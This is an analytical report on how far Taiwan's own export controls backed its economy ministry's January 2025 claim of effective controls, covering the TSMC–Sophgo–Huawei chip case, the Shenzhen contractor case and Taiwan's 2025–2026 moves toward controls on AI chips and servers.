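*How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls*, published in March 2025 by the Global Taiwan Institute, a think tank in Washington, concluded that following US policy had not imposed major financial costs on Taiwanese companies. TSMC had cut off Huawei without lasting damage because other customers wanted more chips than it could make. Most other Taiwanese semiconductor companies either made products below the control thresholds or had permission to continue their business. Taiwan's exports to China had grown after the first restrictions, perhaps partly because Chinese companies were stockpiling.

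This evidence on the 2022 and 2023 controls supports the expectation that Taiwan could withstand another round of controls, but the institute itself expected the newer rules to have major consequences for the industry.

It also concluded that because Taiwanese factories depend on US technology, each expansion of the controls gave Washington more say over what they could sell and to whom. The Global Taiwan Institute described Taiwan as "ceding limited control of its most prized corporate jewel" in the hope of a deeper American commitment to its security. In return, Taiwanese companies got better access to US technology and some protection from Chinese competitors. The institute questioned whether the security commitment would follow under Trump.

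Washington showed this leverage in September 2025, when it revoked an authorization that let TSMC's factory in Nanjing, China, import US equipment without individual licenses. TSMC's annual report had called the authorization permanent but warned that the United States might still end it. This time the Ministry of Economic Affairs did assess the economic effect. Its new minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expected it to be minimal because TSMC made only a small share of its chips in China, according to Chuang and Hsiao in *Taiwan govt stresses cooperation as US strips TSMC Nanjing's VEU*.

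## Did Taiwan's own export controls support the ministry's claim?

Taiwan's export controls only partly supported the ministry's claim. In January 2025, Taiwanese law required permits for many sensitive goods and restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. But sending AI chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan, and Huawei was not on the government's list of restricted foreign companies. For AI chips, the main subject of the AI Diffusion Rule, Taiwan relied mostly on its companies to obey US law. Three months before the ministry spoke, analysts had found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor.

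### Permits and the entity list

Taiwan controls exports of strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) under its Foreign Trade Act of 1993. The International Trade Administration, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, runs the permit system. In March 2025, CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* compared the system with the controls of the United States and several other partners.

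Taiwan had five lists of controlled goods, according to CSIS (2025). The lists of dual-use and military goods followed the European Union's, and the other three covered exports to Russia and Belarus, North Korea, and Iran. Taiwan also had a list of "restricted regions," which included China only for 12 categories of equipment for making semiconductor wafers. Anyone selling to a company on the SHTC entity list needed government permission. A catch-all rule covered other goods that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

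The EU's export control lists follow international agreements that did not include the AI chips BIS had restricted since 2022. The Control Yuan noted that Taiwan models its lists on these agreements but is not a member of them. BIS therefore cannot have had membership in mind when it gave several possible reasons, in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, for trusting chip designers from Taiwan and other partners.

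Hawkins and Wu reported in *Taiwan mulling curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Bloomberg, June 2026) that unauthorized AI chip exports to China were still not a crime in Taiwan. Officials warned sellers that they might be breaking US rules, but could prosecute them only for other offenses, such as falsifying documents. Taiwan is not known to have loosened its controls after January 2025, so the same gap must have existed when the ministry made its statement.

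| US restriction | Taiwan's own law in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment for China | Restrictions on 12 categories |
| AI chips for any buyer in China | No China-wide restriction |
| Sales to Huawei and SMIC, China's top chipmaker | Neither company on the entity list |
| Chips made abroad with US technology | No equivalent |
| Services for advanced chip plants in China | No control in export law, but some limits in other laws |

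CSIS found that no US ally, including Taiwan, had a real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule or had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and chip companies as Washington had. It called Taiwan a "partial exception" to the allies' lack of China-wide controls on advanced chips, probably because of the equipment restrictions. It also found that allies generally had the legal power to control more goods than they did, so weak laws alone did not explain the gap.

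Taiwan showed in 2025 that it could restrict chip exports. It did so against South Africa during a dispute over the location of Taiwan's de facto embassy there, then reversed the decision two days later, according to Hawkins and Wu.

Taiwan protected chipmaking know-how better than it controlled finished chips. Since 2002 the government has limited Taiwanese chipmakers' investments in China. Amendments in 2022 strengthened protection for trade secrets in "national core technologies" and required people who work with these technologies to get approval before traveling to China. The first list of them, published in December 2023, had 22 entries, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometers and below. In October 2024 the government proposed adding ten more, including the design of high-performance AI chips. These measures support the ministry's claim of effective government controls, but they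 could not stop a customer from passing a finished chip to Huawei.

### Enforcing US rules through companies

Taiwan's stated policy was to make sure its companies followed US restrictions. After Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip plants for Huawei's suppliers, then economy minister Wang Mei-hua promised to investigate and ensure that the companies complied with US export controls.

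The supplier briefings mentioned in the ministry's statement were part of this approach. Before the sessions planned for March 2024, the ministry's Industrial Development Administration explained that Chinese companies producing chips above a US performance threshold could not use foundries that relied on US technology. Taipei Times reported that the American Institute in Taiwan had held similar briefings in October 2023. The two senior US officials at those briefings came from the office that distributes chip manufacturing subsidies, so export controls may not have been the only topic.

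The briefings make it hard to argue that large suppliers such as TSMC did not know the rules. But knowing that a Chinese AI chip designer was off limits did not help much if the designer hid what its chips were for or who would use them.

### How a TSMC-made chip reached Huawei

In 2019 TSMC manufactured the Ascend 910A, an AI processor designed by Huawei. TSMC officially stopped doing business with Huawei in 2020 to comply with US export controls. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights examined a later model, the Ascend 910B, and found components made by TSMC. According to CSIS, the US Commerce Department then opened an investigation into TSMC's relationship with Huawei.

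Reuters reported on 26 October that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that a chip it made for Sophgo matched the one in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. On 31 October The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, reported that Sophgo had been transferring TSMC-made chips to Huawei.

On 15 January 2025, Taiwan's ministry said that Tier 1 status should give confidence that companies respect the law. The same day, BIS announced that it was adding Sophgo to the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. BIS also issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, and CSIS writes that observers widely saw the rule as a response to TSMC's role in supplying Huawei.

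The suspension is evidence that TSMC acted once it knew of the problem. But the problem became public only after an outside laboratory took apart a Huawei product, and by then the chips had already left Taiwan. Neither TSMC's customer checks nor the government's permit system had stopped them.

CSIS overstates its evidence when it calls TSMC's role "illicit support of Huawei." The facts it cites show that TSMC made chips for an intermediary, but not that TSMC knew where they were going. CSIS also points to TSMC-made chips in a Huawei laptop and dates their discovery to January 2025, but the Bloomberg story it links to is from January 2024. The laptop does not show that TSMC broke the rules, because Huawei could have bought the chips before the 2020 cutoff and kept them in stock.

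The case is stronger evidence about the government's controls than about TSMC's intentions. The United States wrote the restriction, investigated the possible violation and blacklisted the customer. CSIS describes no comparable action by Taiwan. Even if Taiwan had put Huawei on its entity list in 2024, the listing might not have prevented the sale, because TSMC's recorded customer was Sophgo.

DSET, a Taiwanese government-funded institute, identified another gap in August 2024 research, according to CSIS. The Chinese company Bitmain had engineers in Taiwan work for it remotely and used TSMC for manufacturing and Taiwan's ASE for packaging. According to DSET, this let Bitmain design and build controlled AI chips without moving the engineers to China.

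### The contractors in Shenzhen

Bloomberg's October 2023 report about four Taiwanese companies led the Control Yuan to examine the government's controls on chip exports to China and investment there, and to look for gaps in the law or its enforcement. The companies, L&K Engineering, Topco Scientific, United Integrated Services and Cica-Huntek, had worked on three plants in Shenzhen that apparently belonged to a supply chain Huawei was quietly building. Their work included interiors, wastewater treatment and chemical supply systems. One of the plants belonged to PXW, which the United States had blacklisted in December 2022.

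L&K, Topco and Cica-Huntek said they had not supplied restricted materials or chipmaking equipment. United Integrated Services said it had never signed a contract with Huawei and that its business followed Taiwanese policy and law. Topco added that its subsidiary had won the PXW wastewater contract in early 2022, before the US blacklisted PXW.

Taiwan's export law controlled goods and had no separate controls on services, so the companies may have obeyed it while helping China build chip plants. If so, the case is better evidence of the limits of the government's controls than of companies' respect for the law.

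In a March 2025 report, the Control Yuan said that some Taiwanese businesses had put profit ahead of national security by investing in China without the required approval, and had helped China's technological development. It did not say how many businesses had done this or accuse the four contractors of it.

The report also found that Taiwan's rules on sensitive technology were scattered across several laws, and called for regular reviews and stronger investigation and enforcement. One expert consulted by the Control Yuan said the SHTC rules covered technology connected to goods but not pure technology or important data. Two attempts to pass a broader law had failed after industry objected. The expert recommended a separate export control law and argued against leaving economic security to the Ministry of Economic Affairs.

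The Control Yuan withheld one finding from the public version and sent it only to the ministry, with a request to review its work and make improvements. The request implies criticism but does not reveal the problem.

Kuo Jyh-huei was economy minister when the ministry vouched for Taiwanese companies in its January statement. He had recently chaired Topco, one of the companies Bloomberg named, and held that post at the time of the Bloomberg report. The Control Yuan mentions this in a footnote, and the published text does not accuse him of wrongdoing.

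### Trust in the controls, or need for the chips?

TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to CSIS. Washington needed those chips for its own AI industry and needed Taiwan's cooperation to keep them from China, so it had a reason to put Taiwan in Tier 1 even if it doubted Taiwan's export controls.

Like Taiwan, Singapore had no AI chip controls of its own, but it was in Tier 2. According to Hawkins and Wu, both governments reminded companies to follow US rules and prosecuted suspected smugglers for related offenses, fraud in Singapore and false documents in Taiwan. Washington therefore probably had some reason other than Taiwanese controls on AI chip sales to China for treating the two differently.

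Chipmaking does not explain the whole Tier 1 list either, since New Zealand and Norway were on it without being major chip producers. Close political ties and general confidence in a government could have been enough. South Korea was in Tier 1 although CSIS found that the country had not restricted advanced chip technology beyond the international agreements.

The ministry's explanation could be right if "confidence" meant that Washington expected Taiwan to cooperate, but it is less convincing if it meant that Washington thought Taiwan's controls could prevent diversion on their own. BIS issued the foundry rule two days after announcing the tiers, which suggests that it wanted stronger safeguards of its own at companies such as TSMC.

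### Huawei's listing and the Nanjing decision

On 10 June 2025 the International Trade Administration added several Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, to the SHTC entity list. Taiwanese companies now needed their government's permission to do business with either of the two. The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* (2025) described the change as bringing Taiwan's controls closer to US restrictions on China.

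Taiwan added Huawei by amending its existing list, so the ministry could have done this before January 2025. It had not, although TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei under US rules more than four years earlier. The listing closed an obvious gap, but a Chinese buyer not on the list could still act as an intermediary.

When TSMC's Nanjing plant lost its authorization for US equipment in September 2025, the ministry said Washington's decision affected only the plant's 16-nanometer production, and that TSMC's operations in China made up about 3% of the company's capacity. It noted that the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had lost the same authorization a week earlier, and urged Taiwanese companies to strengthen compliance, Taiwan News reported.

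The decision is weak evidence about Taiwan's export controls because it concerned US equipment going to a factory in China and also affected South Korean companies. As it had before, the ministry treated US rules as rules for companies to follow and did not publicly contest them.

### The 2026 talks on AI chip controls

President Lai Ching-te promised in 2025 to address US concerns about export controls, but did not say what those concerns were. Taiwan then made commitments on export controls in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two sides signed in February 2026. The agreement also lowered US tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%.

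In May 2026 Taiwan made its first known detentions of alleged AI chip smugglers, on a charge of falsifying documents. Hawkins and Wu reported on 9 June that officials were considering controls on sales to every customer in China, probably for chips above a certain level of processing power. Such a rule could cover intermediaries that a list of named companies would miss. That evening the ministry confirmed that it was discussing controls on advanced chips with Washington, according to the Central News Agency's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴？* (2026).

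Kung Ming-hsin, Kuo's successor as economy minister, told lawmakers on 17 June that his ministry had begun amending the relevant laws. He said it first had to consult the national security, science and finance authorities, as reported in TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026).

Taiwanese prosecutors brought a larger case in August. They charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro, with using false paperwork to send 74 servers to China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs officers had seized another 56 servers before they left Taiwan. The seizures show that Taiwan could enforce existing laws against smugglers, although it acted too late to stop the first 74 servers.

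Kung confirmed in October that Taiwan planned to add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reported that violators would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. Kung attributed the plan to the trade agreement, saying that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones." He gave no start date, according to *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報). In November, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry also planned to align its regulations with the US foreign direct product rule.

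The wider controls were still under study on 6 December 2026, when the ministry said it was discussing them with companies. It also said that several cases of AI servers possibly diverted to China were under judicial investigation and that it was working with US authorities on them. *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reported that the ministry had held 18 sessions that year to remind businesses to follow Taiwanese and foreign export rules and check their customers. On 4 December, Nvidia had disclosed that it was re-evaluating some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan to ensure they complied with US rules.

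The growth of server smuggling may have made the need for a Taiwanese law clearer in 2026 than in January 2025. But nearly two years after citing Tier 1 status as grounds for confidence, the ministry was still working to make unauthorized AI chip exports to China a crime in their own right.
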